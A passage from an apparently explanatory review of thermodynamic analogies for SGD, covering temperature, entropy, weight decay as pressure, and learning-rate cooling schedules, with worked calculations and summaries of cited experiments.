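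*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) also allows flat directions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound on the excess loss after n steps has one term that falls as 1/n and another that scales like the thermal loss, in proportion to η times the gradient noise at the minimum. When this noise is zero, only the first term remains, for any constant learning rate below 2/β, where β is the largest sharpness any example's loss can have.

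These results do not explain why the large network has a positive temperature at moderate learning rates. The steps are probably too large for the weights to settle at the minima that fit all the data. In a regression, such steps would make the weights diverge, but weights confined to the sphere stay in regions where the gradients of different examples still point in different directions. If so, T in this range describes motion across a wide region, and the formulas for thermal motion around a single minimum may not apply.

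### A large network that had not quite reached zero noise

Near a point that minimises every example's loss, all the gradients shrink in proportion to the distance from it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore expected the typical mini-batch gradient to shrink as fast as the full gradient, so a log-log plot of one against the other should have a slope of 1.

In the large convolutional network at η = 0.00002, the slope was about 0.78, so when the full gradient fell tenfold, the mini-batch gradients fell only sixfold. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that this network was not large enough, relative to its data, to be fully in the regime where the noise vanishes. Classifying every image correctly does not guarantee that regime, because with the usual cross-entropy loss, an example can still have a gradient as long as the network gives the correct label a probability below 1.

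The claim that T reaches zero depends on whether the slope is 1 or 0.78. With a slope of 1, the noise adds variance and the loss removes it, both in proportion to r², so the weights can converge all the way if the learning rate is low enough. With a slope of 0.78, the noise adds variance in proportion to r^1.56, which shrinks more slowly than r² near the minimum. If the slope stayed at 0.78, the noise would eventually add variance as fast as the loss removes it, and the weights would stop converging. A rough balance between the two gives a leftover loss proportional to about η^4.5. Halving the learning rate would then cut that loss by a factor of about 23, so the temperature at low rates would be tiny but not zero.

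The slope might instead rise to 1 later in training, or the mini-batch gradients might level off. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that finding out would take an impractical number of steps, possibly beyond the limits of numerical precision. They therefore trained on fewer images, which makes the same network larger relative to its data. The slope rose towards 1, and smaller data sets also raised it in ResNet-18. In a wider ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio of the full gradient to the noise levelled off while both kept shrinking, as expected when a network can fit every example.

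In their later paper, Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the noise directly. They trained a ResNet-18 large enough to fit all of CIFAR-10, this time with weight decay and a fixed effective learning rate. The total gradient noise settled at a constant level at the three highest rates, but at lower rates it was still falling long after the first 10,000 steps. This supports the explanation more directly than dU/dS does, although it also shows only a decline towards zero.

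### How much a rising temperature proves

Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose T so that the free energy would be lowest at the observed learning rate, so finding the minimum there does not by itself test the hypothesis. The hypothesis would have failed if no T had worked, or if T had fallen as the learning rate rose. For a smooth curve on which entropy rises with the learning rate, avoiding either failure is equivalent to the loss curving upwards when plotted against entropy.

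Many systems would meet this condition. If the spread of the weights grows as any power of η, the entropy grows as log η. If the loss also grows as a power of η, then the loss is an exponential function of the entropy and curves upwards. A loss proportional to √η or η³ would therefore meet the condition, as would the linear loss that the simple thermal formula predicts. The result supports a temperature that rises with the learning rate, but not the formula T = ησ_g²/2.

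The way the data were analyzed also made success somewhat more likely. Sadrtdinov and colleagues smoothed the curves of loss and entropy before calculating T, which can remove small reversals. They accepted a range of temperatures for each learning rate, allowing the free energy to exceed its minimum by up to 0.01 in the small network and 0.04 in the large one. The range of learning rates was also narrower in the large networks, where the highest was 5 to 11 times the lowest, compared with 39 to 56 times in the small ones.

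The entropy estimate is the weakest measurement, because the small network has 24,408 trainable weights and 1,000 points are too few to map a distribution in that many dimensions. But the estimate responds correctly to a change of scale: doubling every distance between points adds D log 2 to both the estimate and the true entropy. The estimate of dU/dS is therefore correct if a higher learning rate only widens the distribution. If the learning rate also changes the distribution's shape, the error in the entropy can vary with η and distort the temperature curve.

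More samples would barely reduce the estimator's bias. In the later paper, which uses a similar estimator, Sadrtdinov and colleagues say the bias is of order N^(−2/D) for N samples and D weights. Halving it for 24,408 weights would take about 2^12,204 times as many samples. They instead assume that the bias is roughly the same in all the distributions they compare.

Flat directions cause a further error, because the samples come from a limited stretch of training. If the weights do not have time to relax along a direction during that stretch, they follow a random walk whose width is proportional to η instead of √η. If most directions were like this, the estimated entropy would rise twice as fast with log η, and dU/dS would be half the true temperature. The estimated T would still rise with the learning rate, so this trend is more reliable than the value of T.

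### A temperature measured from the response to a push

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the same contrast without estimating entropy. They studied a single-layer classifier that separates two clouds of random points, whose training can be calculated almost exactly when the number of dimensions is very large. They obtained the temperature by comparing how much the weights fluctuate with how far they move under a small force. For a bead on a spring of stiffness k, a steady force h shifts the average position by h/k, and the variance of the position is T/k. Dividing the variance by the shift per unit of force gives the temperature T.

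When the classifier could not fit all the points, the fluctuations and the response were proportional over both short and long times, so one temperature described both timescales. This temperature rose with the learning rate and was 0.015 at η = 0.1 with a tenth of the data in each batch. When the classifier could fit every point, the temperature fell to zero by the end of training. The proportionality is stronger evidence for a single temperature than a rising dU/dS, because directions with different temperatures and relaxation times would generally break it. But the clouds have the same width in every direction, which makes a single temperature much more likely here than in a real network.

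Noise can affect which solution training reaches even when the final temperature is zero. Mignacco and Urbani started two copies of the classifier from the same weights and gave them different batches. The copies stopped at different solutions, and they used the distance between these solutions to measure how noisy the training had been. Noisier training also tended to end in wider parts of the region of solutions.

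They also varied the batch size, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues did not. The temperature was highest at intermediate batch sizes, whereas a temperature proportional to η/B would be highest at the smallest ones. At least part of this difference arises because their update sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, so a smaller batch also means a smaller step. The noise variance is then proportional to b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of the data in the batch.

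Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested only plain SGD. Heavy-ball momentum would be a useful check on their method, because on a quadratic it should multiply T by 1/(1 − β). Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, has no such simple factor. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) compared plain SGD, SGD with Nesterov momentum and Adam on a low-loss path between trained solutions. The noise drove the weights back towards an end of the path, and did so faster at higher learning rates. Adam and SGD with Nesterov momentum both responded more strongly to changes in curvature than plain SGD did. The temperature curve may therefore have a different shape under Adam, whose variants train most language models, than under plain SGD.

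## Normalised networks with weight decay

The free-energy experiments in the previous section held the length of the weight vector at 1. In ordinary training the length changes, and in networks with normalisation layers it affects how fast the network learns. Weight decay and gradient noise together bring the length to a steady value. The temperature then grows as the square root of the learning rate, rather than linearly as it does for a single quadratic.

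### Why the length drops out of the loss

A batch normalisation layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, subtracts their average over the mini-batch and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights that feed into it double, the outputs and their standard deviation both double, and the division cancels the change. The loss therefore satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for any positive number c, where w is the vector of weights. This property, called scale invariance, holds exactly only if every trainable weight feeds into such a layer.

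Since the loss does not depend on the length of w, the gradient is always perpendicular to w. The gradient also shrinks as w grows, because the same small sideways step turns a vector of twice the length only half as far and so changes the loss half as much. Let r be the length of w, and let g₁ be the mini-batch gradient for the same direction at length 1. The actual gradient is g₁/r, so one step moves the weights by η|g₁|/r. This turns a vector of length r through an angle of about η|g₁|/r².

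The direction therefore changes as if r were 1 and the learning rate were η/r², which is called the effective learning rate. Doubling r slows this change as much as dividing η by four.

### How noise and weight decay set the length

By Pythagoras, a step perpendicular to w always makes it longer. Without weight decay, r would keep growing and the effective learning rate would keep falling. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at every step, so

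r′² = (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²|g₁|²/r².

Sadrtdinov and colleagues derive the same balance in continuous time. Their isotropic noise model assumes Gaussian noise of equal variance in all d − 1 directions perpendicular to w, where d is the number of weights. In this section, σ_g² stands for that variance at r = 1. If the noise is much larger than the full gradient, |g₁|² averages σ_g²(d − 1). For small ηλ, weight decay takes 2ηλr² off r² at each step and the noise adds η²σ_g²(d − 1)/r². The two cancel when

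r⁴ = ησ_g²(d − 1)/(2λ).

Putting the effective learning rate into the usual formula for temperature gives

T = (η/r²)σ_g²/2 = √(ηλσ_g²/(2(d − 1))).

Once w reaches its steady length, each step turns it by an angle of √(2ηλ) regardless of the noise strength, because stronger noise also makes w longer. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) credits van Laarhoven (2017) with the first version of this result, an effective rate of √(ηλ). *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) obtained the factor of 2 and concluded that weight decay only corrects the growth in length and does not regularise these networks.

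The table shows four combinations of η and λ, with a total noise σ_g²(d − 1) of 1.

| η | λ | Length r | η/r² | T, relative to first row | 1/(4ηλ), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.0005 | 4.47 | 0.02 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.24 | 0.02 | 2 | 1,250 |
| 0.4 | 0.000125 | 6.32 | 0.01 | 1 | 5,000 |

Quadrupling η only doubles T, because r² doubles as well. Quadrupling λ also doubles T. Sharpness and noise variance both scale as 1/r², so the spread of the weights, √(ησ_g²/2a), is the same at any length r, where a is the sharpness at r = 1. Weight decay shortens w without narrowing this spread, so the spread covers a wider angle and raises the loss more.

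Near a quadratic minimum, the thermal loss is

(d − 1)T/2 = √(ηλσ_g²(d − 1)/8).

The temperature T grows as √η, so dividing the learning rate by four only halves it. The slope of the loss against T is still ½ per direction, but the slope against η is not constant. The square-root law depends only on the total noise, so the noise need not be equal in all directions, but the total must stay the same when η changes.

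In real networks, each normalised layer is usually scale-invariant on its own, and its weights have their own length. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that weight decay brings the ratio of gradient to weight length to the same value in all such layers. The layers therefore turn at the same rate, but their temperatures can still differ because T also depends on a layer's noise and number of weights. So a single T for the whole network is an approximation even if the noise within each layer is isotropic.

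### A slow approach to the steady length

Multiplying the balance for r² by 2r² shows that, for small steps, r⁴ changes at each step by

−4ηλr⁴ + 2η²σ_g²(d − 1).

The gap between r⁴ and its steady value therefore shrinks by a fraction 4ηλ per step and falls to 37% of its initial size after 1/(4ηλ) steps. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this relaxation time is 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. Motion within the minimum can be much faster. For example, with η/r² = 0.01, a direction of sharpness 1 relaxes in about 100 steps.

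Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, derived this relaxation and named ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. (The paper at one point gives the steady effective rate as proportional to 1/√(ηλ), which is the scaling of its inverse.) When η drops tenfold, the effective rate also drops tenfold at first. It then rises as w shortens, and settles a factor of √10 (about 3.2) below its old value. They suggest this is why the error often rises gradually after a cut in the learning rate. In the example above, the relaxation time after the cut is 50,000 steps, so thermal loss would fall in proportion to η if measured soon after the cut, but would follow the square-root law if measured much later.

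Li and colleagues tested the relaxation time on VGG16, an image classifier. Once the network had settled, they cut η tenfold and raised λ tenfold, which left ηλ unchanged but reduced the effective rate to a tenth of its value. The network's recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ). They also trained a small digit classifier on three schedules that began with different values of η or λ and ended with the same ηλ. Averaged over 500 runs per schedule, the training and test errors agreed across the schedules once ηλ was the same.

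The weights may not have reached a stationary distribution even when their length is steady. In a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, the distance between weight vectors from the same run kept growing until it was comparable to r. Li and colleagues therefore conjecture an equilibrium only for the network's outputs, reached within a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

### Adam and language models

AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, takes steps whose length hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The balance then gives r² proportional to η/λ, and the effective learning rate is η/r instead of η/r². Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate that AdamW turns the weights by

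√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

per step, where β₁ is its momentum coefficient. The dependence on √(ηλ) is therefore the same as for SGD. Their derivation treats training as a random walk, but they found that its predictions held well in a variety of networks.

Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, yet the effective learning rate predicts their loss closely. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters with different learning rates and weight lengths but the same effective rate, η/r, at every step. In all 26 comparisons, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random seed in one of the models made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. A run without weight decay reproduced the loss of a run with λ = 0.1 to within 0.005 after they adjusted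 η to match the effective rate. This is strong evidence that weight decay acts mainly through the effective rate, though none of these experiments measured a temperature.

Scale invariance cannot fully explain the match. Fixing the adjustable scale factors in the normalisation layers makes a transformer closer to scale-invariant, but in one test it increased the mismatch from 0.005 to 0.018.

Earlier settings can also affect weight lengths for the rest of a run. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters in which early weight decay shortened the weights to 12–16% of their length in a run without decay. At the end of training, long after the decay had stopped, they were still 60–66% as long as in the run without decay.

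### Weight decay as pressure

Sadrtdinov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the steady length has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT. The pressure p is the weight decay λ, the volume V is r²/2, and the gas constant R is (d − 1)/2. Stronger weight decay reduces the volume, and a higher temperature increases it.

At fixed temperature and pressure, a gas minimises the Gibbs energy, G = U − TS + pV. In the isotropic model, U is the average loss and pV is λr²/2, the usual penalty on large weights. The entropy S includes a term (d − 1) log r, because a larger sphere has more room. The length therefore minimises

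λr²/2 − T(d − 1) log r,

which gives r² = T(d − 1)/λ, the steady length again. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose the definition of volume to make this work, so the gas law restates the formula for the length and does not test it independently.

The analogy gives two heat capacities. If the length is fixed, heat can only raise the loss, and the heat capacity is C_V = dU/dT. If λ is fixed instead, the weights also expand against the pressure, which takes additional heat:

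C_p = C_V + R.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated C_V and C_p for the loss L = 1 + μ·w/r, where μ is a fixed vector of length 1. This loss is lowest when w points directly away from μ. At low temperature U is (d − 1)T/2, so C_V = (d − 1)/2, as equipartition predicts for d − 1 directions, and C_p = d − 1. Their simulations used three weights, for which these formulas give C_V = 1 and C_p = 2.

In this model, raising λ at fixed η has the same effect as compressing a gas slowly without letting heat escape. The sphere shrinks and the temperature T rises, but the entropy S stays constant. The simulated loss, length and entropy all closely followed the theory.

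### A test on ResNet-18

To test the analogy on a real network, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many combinations of η and λ, for a million steps each. They made the network fully scale-invariant by normalising after every convolutional layer and freezing the last layer. They also narrowed it to 43,692 trainable weights to keep it from fitting all the training data.

Predictions of r from the gradient noise measured in each run were close except at large η and λ, where the weights were longer than predicted. The isotropic formula leaves out the full gradient, which also lengthens w. Adding the full gradient's squared length to σ_g²(d − 1) brought the predictions closer to the measurements.

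The second test used a Maxwell relation, one of the equations that connect changes in entropy to changes in quantities that are easier to measure. Here it states that

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2,

where each derivative holds the other setting fixed. They estimated S from 1,000 weight vectors per run and smoothed the estimates with a quadratic function of log η and log λ. The two sides then differed by at most about 3%.

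We learn little about thermodynamics from this agreement, because scale invariance alone implies the relation. Suppose we multiply the starting weights by c and η by c², and divide λ by c². The gradients shrink by a factor of c, so every update is c times as long, and the new run is a copy of the old one scaled by c. Its entropy is higher by (d − 1) log c, while log η rises by 2 log c and log λ falls by the same amount, which gives the Maxwell relation. The argument involves no temperature and no assumption about the noise. The 3% therefore mainly reflects how accurate the entropy estimates were and how fully the runs had settled.

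Errors were larger in a four-layer convolutional network, averaging 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and 12.3% on CIFAR-100, with maximums of 17.6% and 23.3%. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the errors partly to variation in the gradient noise, but the enlarged-copy argument allows for any such variation. Their other explanation, that entropy estimates are unreliable near the edges of the range, is more likely.

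They also trained a more typical ResNet-18, in which 1,600 of the 176,152 weights were not scale-invariant. The Maxwell relation held to within 8.6%, but the weight vector w was consistently longer than predicted, because the gradients were not exactly perpendicular to it.

### Where the square-root temperature fails

In the ResNet-18 runs, the noise level σ_g² varied, mainly with ηλ, so T did not follow √(ηλ) exactly. At λ = 0.1, T fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that at high ηλ the weights settle in a different region of the loss landscape.

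The energy is also a problem, because when the noise is unequal, it is an unknown potential instead of the loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not calculate this potential for ResNet-18, so they could not measure either heat capacity there. The values (d − 1)/2 and d − 1 are therefore results for the solvable model, and the heat capacities of ResNet-18 may be quite different.

The steady state can also break down in networks large enough to fit all their data. As the gradients vanish, weight decay keeps shortening w, which raises the effective learning rate until the steps become too large. Li and colleagues saw this even without mini-batch noise, in a network that was trained on the full gradient of 1,000 images and kept jumping between almost zero loss and high loss. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) likewise attributes loss spikes to the combination of normalisation and weight decay.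 In its digit classifier without normalisation, weight decay did not reliably cause spikes at a modest learning rate.

### Other heat capacities

Some researchers define heat capacity without using the learning rate as a temperature. *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (Jules, Brener and colleagues, 2023) added artificial noise of known temperature T to full-batch gradient descent, so the step size did not affect T. The network had 900 parameters and classified 300 random points. The average loss rose linearly with T, and the slope matched the heat capacity calculated from the size of the loss fluctuations. Equipartition then implies that the loss constrained only about 20 to 60 directions.

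However, the minimum was not quadratic, because its sharpness grew in proportion to T instead of staying constant. Jules and colleagues attribute this to the exponential shape of the classification loss. Where the loss is shaped like e^(−x), its curvature equals its value, so the sharpness rises with the loss. A linear rise in loss with temperature alone therefore does not show that the minimum is quadratic.

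LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, instead use 1/N as the temperature, where N is the number of training examples. This is the temperature of the Bayesian posterior that Mandt and colleagues tried to sample with SGD. The energy U is the average loss on a new example, and the "learning capacity" is its slope against 1/N:

C = dU/d(1/N) = −N² dU/dN.

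For a regular model with K parameters and plenty of data, U exceeds its minimum by K/(2N), so C is K/2. This again matches equipartition, but here the extra loss comes from estimating the parameters from finite data, and it is present even if the weights are not moving.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured this quantity by training 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes and fitting a curve to their test losses. LeNet has 43,746 weights, almost as many as the narrow ResNet-18, so K/2 would be 21,873 if the data constrained every weight. They measured a capacity of 231 for LeNet on MNIST digits, with an uncertainty of 204. Across the deep networks they trained on standard image and text data sets, the capacity ranged from 0.04% to 1.9% of the number of weights.

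In most of these networks, the capacity levelled off at both small and large sample sizes. Chen and colleagues compare this to the freezing of degrees of freedom in physical systems. Where C is constant, the remaining test loss falls as C/N. For LeNet at 50,000 examples, doubling the data would lower the test loss by only about 0.002. They describe the link between sample size and inverse temperature as "just a pattern matching exercise". The capacity they define does not predict how the loss responds to a change in η.

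## Lowering the learning rate: when equilibrium is lost

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end to remove thermal loss. If the rate falls slowly enough, the thermal loss shrinks in proportion to it, as the equilibrium formulas predict. But the learning rate also sets how fast the weights respond, so they take longer to reach equilibrium as the rate falls. On a single quadratic, the schedule that removes thermal loss fastest keeps the weights out of equilibrium throughout.

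### A sudden drop

Let ℓ be the thermal loss of the single quadratic with constant noise and small steps. The gradient removes a fraction 2aη of it at every step and the noise adds ½aη²σ_g², so with time t counted in steps,

dℓ/dt = −2aηℓ + ½aη²σ_g² = −2aη(ℓ − Cη),

where C = σ_g²/4 is the heat capacity against η. The thermal loss moves towards Cη, its equilibrium value at the current learning rate, and the speed of the approach is also proportional to η.

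Suppose the weights are in equilibrium at a rate η_A, which then drops to η_B. The solution is

ℓ(t) = Cη_B + C(η_A − η_B) exp(−2aη_B t),

so the gap to the new equilibrium shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/(2aη_B) steps. With a = 1, σ_g = 1 and a drop from 0.1 to 0.01, this takes 50 steps. The thermal loss falls from 0.025 to 0.011 in that time and to 0.0029 after 200 steps, on its way to 0.0025.

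Liu and colleagues compare this with Fourier's law of heat conduction, in which heat flows between two bodies in proportion to their temperature difference. A hot object that touches a large cold one therefore cools exponentially. They also relate the result to the second law of thermodynamics, since the object cannot become colder than its surroundings, just as ℓ never falls below Cη_B.

The comparison fails in one respect: colder surroundings always cool an object faster, whereas the rate of approach in SGD, 2aη_B, falls in proportion to the new temperature. The table shows the effect of different drops from η = 0.1, again with a = σ_g = 1. (These are small-step values, and the exact ones are at most about 5% higher.)

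| New rate η_B | Equilibrium thermal loss | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.02 | 0.0050 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | 0.0025 |
| 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.0100 | 0.00125 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0205 | 0.0036 |

If only 100 steps remain, dropping the learning rate to 0.001 leaves more than 80% of the original thermal loss. With that few steps, the best single drop is to about 0.0145, which leaves a loss of 0.0048. With 1,000 steps, the best drop is to about 0.0026, which leaves a loss of 0.0008.

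### How slow is slow enough

Now let η fall gradually, by an amount r per step. The equilibrium value Cη falls by Cr per step, which widens the gap between ℓ and Cη, while relaxation closes a fraction 2aη of the gap. The two effects balance when the gap is about Cr/(2aη). This is small compared with Cη only if

r ≪ 2aη²,

which is the quasi-static condition. It tightens quickly as training cools, because halving the learning rate means that it must change four times as slowly.

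A linear decay from η₀ to zero over N steps has r = η₀/N throughout, so it must violate the condition at some point. This happens near

η = √(η₀/(2aN)).

Flat directions lose equilibrium first. With η₀ = 0.1, N = 1,000 and curvature a = 1, the weights fall out of equilibrium near η = 0.007, about 70 steps before the end. With a = 0.01, they do so near η = 0.07, less than a third of the way through.

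Solving the equation over the whole decay gives the thermal loss that remains when η reaches zero. At a = 1, this loss is 0.0022, about 1.25 times the equilibrium value at the point of failure. At a = 0.01, the thermal loss only falls from 0.025 to 0.0187. Even in a sharp direction, making the decay four times as long only halves the remaining loss.

### The fastest cooling schedule

Liu and colleagues looked for the learning rate η that reduces the thermal loss ℓ most at each step. For a given ℓ, the loss does not change at η = 0, where the weights do not move, or at η = ℓ/C, where they are already in equilibrium. Since dℓ/dt is a parabola in η, the loss falls fastest midway between these values, at η = ℓ/(2C).

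If the weights start in equilibrium at a rate η, then ℓ = Cη and the best first move is to halve the learning rate at once. From then on dℓ/dt = −aℓ²/(2C), which gives

ℓ(t) = Cη/(1 + t/t_h), η_t = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη).

After the initial halving, both the learning rate and the thermal loss take t_h steps to halve again. Both eventually fall as 1/t, like the 1/n step sizes that Robbins and Monro used.

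Since η_t = ℓ/(2C), the thermal loss is always 2Cη_t, twice its equilibrium value at the current learning rate. (Liu and colleagues equate it with Cη_t in their main text but include the factor of 2 in their appendix.) The learning rate falls by aη_t² per step. The quasi-static condition requires this drop to be far less than 2aη_t², but it is always half of that, so the best schedule is never quasi-static.

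Staying close to equilibrium means taking longer to reduce the loss. Among schedules of the form η_t = k/(at), k = 1 reduces the loss fastest at late times. For k above ½, the thermal loss settles at 2k/(2k − 1) times its equilibrium value. Keeping it within 10% of equilibrium requires k = 5.5, and the thermal loss after a given number of steps is then three times as high as with k = 1. Cooling too fast is even worse, because the loss falls more slowly than 1/t when k is below ½.

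Choosing k = 1 is also best statistically, because it balances each new gradient correctly against all the earlier ones. A mini-batch gradient g at position x gives an estimate of where the minimum lies, x − g/a, with variance σ_g²/a². On the fastest schedule, 1/σ² grows by a²/σ_g² at each step, where σ is the current spread. The variance of the weight after many steps is therefore about σ_g²/(a²t), the same as for an average of t independent estimates.

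On a single quadratic, the rule that looks only one step ahead is optimal for any number of steps, as Wu, Ren and colleagues proved in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). A smaller variance now leads to a smaller variance later, whatever schedule follows. *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (2012) had already derived the rule for a noisy quadratic.

The schedule also puts a limit on the cost of starting hot. To bring the thermal loss down to the equilibrium value for some low rate η_m takes

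(2/(aη_m)) × (1 − η_m/η)

steps, which is less than 2/(aη_m) however high the starting rate η. With a = 1 and η_m = 0.001, it takes 1,800 steps from η = 0.01 and 1,980 steps from η = 0.1. (Liu and colleagues give this formula as the time for the learning rate to reach η_m, but it would get there in about half the time because of the initial halving.) They conclude that a higher rate earlier in training hardly lengthens the decay that has to follow.

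They tested the schedule on 10,000 weights that all had sharpness 2, with σ_g = 0.1. After 10,000 steps at η = 0.1, they cooled the weights with schedules of the form bη/(1 + t/t_h), using many combinations of b and t_h. The final loss was lowest at b = 0.5 and t_h = 10, as predicted. The simulation follows nearly the same equations as the theory, so it mainly confirms that the small-step approximation works at ηa = 0.2.

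Liu and colleagues also derived the schedule for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. The schedule has the same form, including the initial halving, but t_h becomes √(2π)σ_g/(aη). Noise therefore raises the thermal loss and also slows the cooling, because it makes the sign less reliable.

### When directions differ in sharpness

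The best t_h depends on a, so no single learning rate schedule is fastest in every direction. In a second simulation, Liu and colleagues spread the sharpnesses from 0.01 to 100 and tried t_h = 10, 100 and 1,000. The final loss was roughly the same in all the sharp directions, where the weights stayed close to equilibrium and equipartition held. It was higher in the flat directions, which had not had time to cool.

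A calculation with two directions shows how much this matters. Both directions have σ_g = 1 and start in equilibrium at η = 0.1, and each schedule lasts 1,000 steps.

| Schedule | Thermal loss, a = 1 | Thermal loss, a = 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η = 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| Fastest for a = 1 (t_h = 20) | 0.0005 | 0.0233 | 0.0238 |
| Fastest for a = 0.01 (t_h = 2,000) | 0.0084 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
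| Linear decay to zero | 0.0022 | 0.0187 | 0.0209 |

Each tuned schedule is the best for its own direction, but the linear decay has the lowest total loss. It keeps the learning rate high long enough to cool the flat direction somewhat, then lowers it enough to cool the sharp one. The schedule tuned for a = 1 lowers the learning rate so early that the flat direction keeps 93% of its thermal loss.

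Wu and colleagues call this preference for early cooling short-horizon bias. Lowering the learning rate immediately reduces the loss in the sharp directions, so a rule that minimises the loss after the next step lowers the rate too soon, and the loss in the flat directions then falls little. The researchers simulated a quadratic with 1,000 directions of very different sharpness, where the noise variance in each direction equalled its sharpness. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with the one-step rule, 42.19 with the best constant settings and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the final loss. All three also adjusted the momentum. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it. During those steps, the loss in the sharp directions hardly fell.

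These losses include the initial distance from the minimum as well as thermal loss, so the comparison does not test cooling alone. But the effect requires noise, since the one-step rule matched the optimised schedule when there was none.

The bias also appeared in a small digit classifier. Wu and colleagues fitted one decay schedule to minimise the training loss after 100 steps and another to minimise it after 20,000 steps, then trained the classifier with each for 20,000 steps. The schedule fitted to 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the other's.

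### Noise that fades by itself

Cooling is useful only if some noise remains at the minimum. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, studied a quadratic on which the noise is proportional to the gradient, with a standard deviation of σ₁ times the gradient's size. Each SGD step then multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by

(1 − ηa)² + η²σ₁²a²,

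and adds nothing. The best schedule is a constant learning rate of 1/(a(1 + σ₁²)). With σ₁ = 1, for example, this halves the average loss at every step, and a lower rate would only slow the descent. Networks that can fit all their training data come close to this case.

Sign descent still needs cooling here. Its steps have length η however small the gradient becomes, so a weight within η/2 of the minimum overshoots to a point more than η/2 away. The loss therefore levels off at a value proportional to η². This also applies, in modified form, to methods that rescale the whole gradient to a fixed length. In simulations with 20 directions, a final cooldown improved both kinds of method by about six orders of magnitude but made plain SGD worse. When Singh and colleagues added constant noise, all the methods benefited from cooling.

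Real noise can lie between the constant and proportional cases. In an experiment on a classification task, the noise variance grew as the size of the gradient to the power 1.12, compared with 0 for constant noise and 2 for proportional noise. The bound on the squared distance from the minimum then scales as η^2.3. If the loss follows this bound, halving the learning rate cuts the remaining loss to about a fifth, whereas with constant noise it would only fall by half.

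### Testing whether training has become stationary

In a real network, neither a nor C is known, so it is hard to tell whether the thermal loss has reached its equilibrium value for the current learning rate. A flat loss curve is a poor guide because the loss fluctuates from batch to batch. Yaida's fluctuation-dissipation relations provide a more specific test for equilibrium.

If the distribution of the weights has become stationary, the average squared length of the weight vector θ no longer changes. One step of plain SGD changes it by −2ηθ·g + η²|g|², where g is the mini-batch gradient and θ·g is the sum of each weight times its gradient. Setting the average change to zero gives

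⟨θ·g⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over the stationary distribution. Both sides are cheap to measure during training.

For the single quadratic, with small steps and position measured from the minimum, the ratio of the left side to the right is ℓ/(Cη), so it measures how far the thermal loss is above equilibrium. The ratio is about 10 just after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, then falls towards 1. On the fastest cooling schedule, it stays at 2.

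Yaida tested the relation on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with a momentum of 0.9. With momentum, the right side uses the average squared velocity instead of the squared gradient. Both networks were trained with batches of 100 and some weight decay; without it, a classifier's weights can keep growing forever. He averaged each side over the second half of the steps so far, to exclude the early approach to equilibrium.

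During 100 epochs at η = 0.1, the two sides converged in both networks. He then continued training at successively lower rates, and the two sides converged again each time. They took longer at lower rates, as expected from the relaxation time. For the MNIST network, he allowed 500 epochs at η = 0.05 and 1,000 epochs at η = 0.003.

The relation can also control the learning rate. Yaida's adaptive schedule trains until the two averages agree to within 1%, then lowers η by 10% and starts new averages. In both networks, trained without momentum, the schedule eventually reached about the same accuracy as a preset one that cut the rate tenfold every 100 epochs. It also did better than AMSGrad (a variant of Adam) with default settings.

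On a single quadratic, waiting for 1% agreement before each 10% cut in the learning rate would take about six times as many steps as the fastest schedule to reach the same low thermal loss, even if the test could measure that loss instantly. Halving the rate whenever the ratio falls to 2 would take only about 10% more steps than the fastest schedule. The longer wait for 1% agreement is less wasteful in a real network, where it gives flat directions time to relax.

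Yaida points out that agreement between the two sides is necessary for stationarity but does not prove it. The test sums over all directions, so a direction above its equilibrium loss can offset one below it, and a few slow directions among many barely affect the total. Itin checks stationarity with a related balance, based on the loss, that applies to any optimiser whose update is independent of the batch used to measure the loss.

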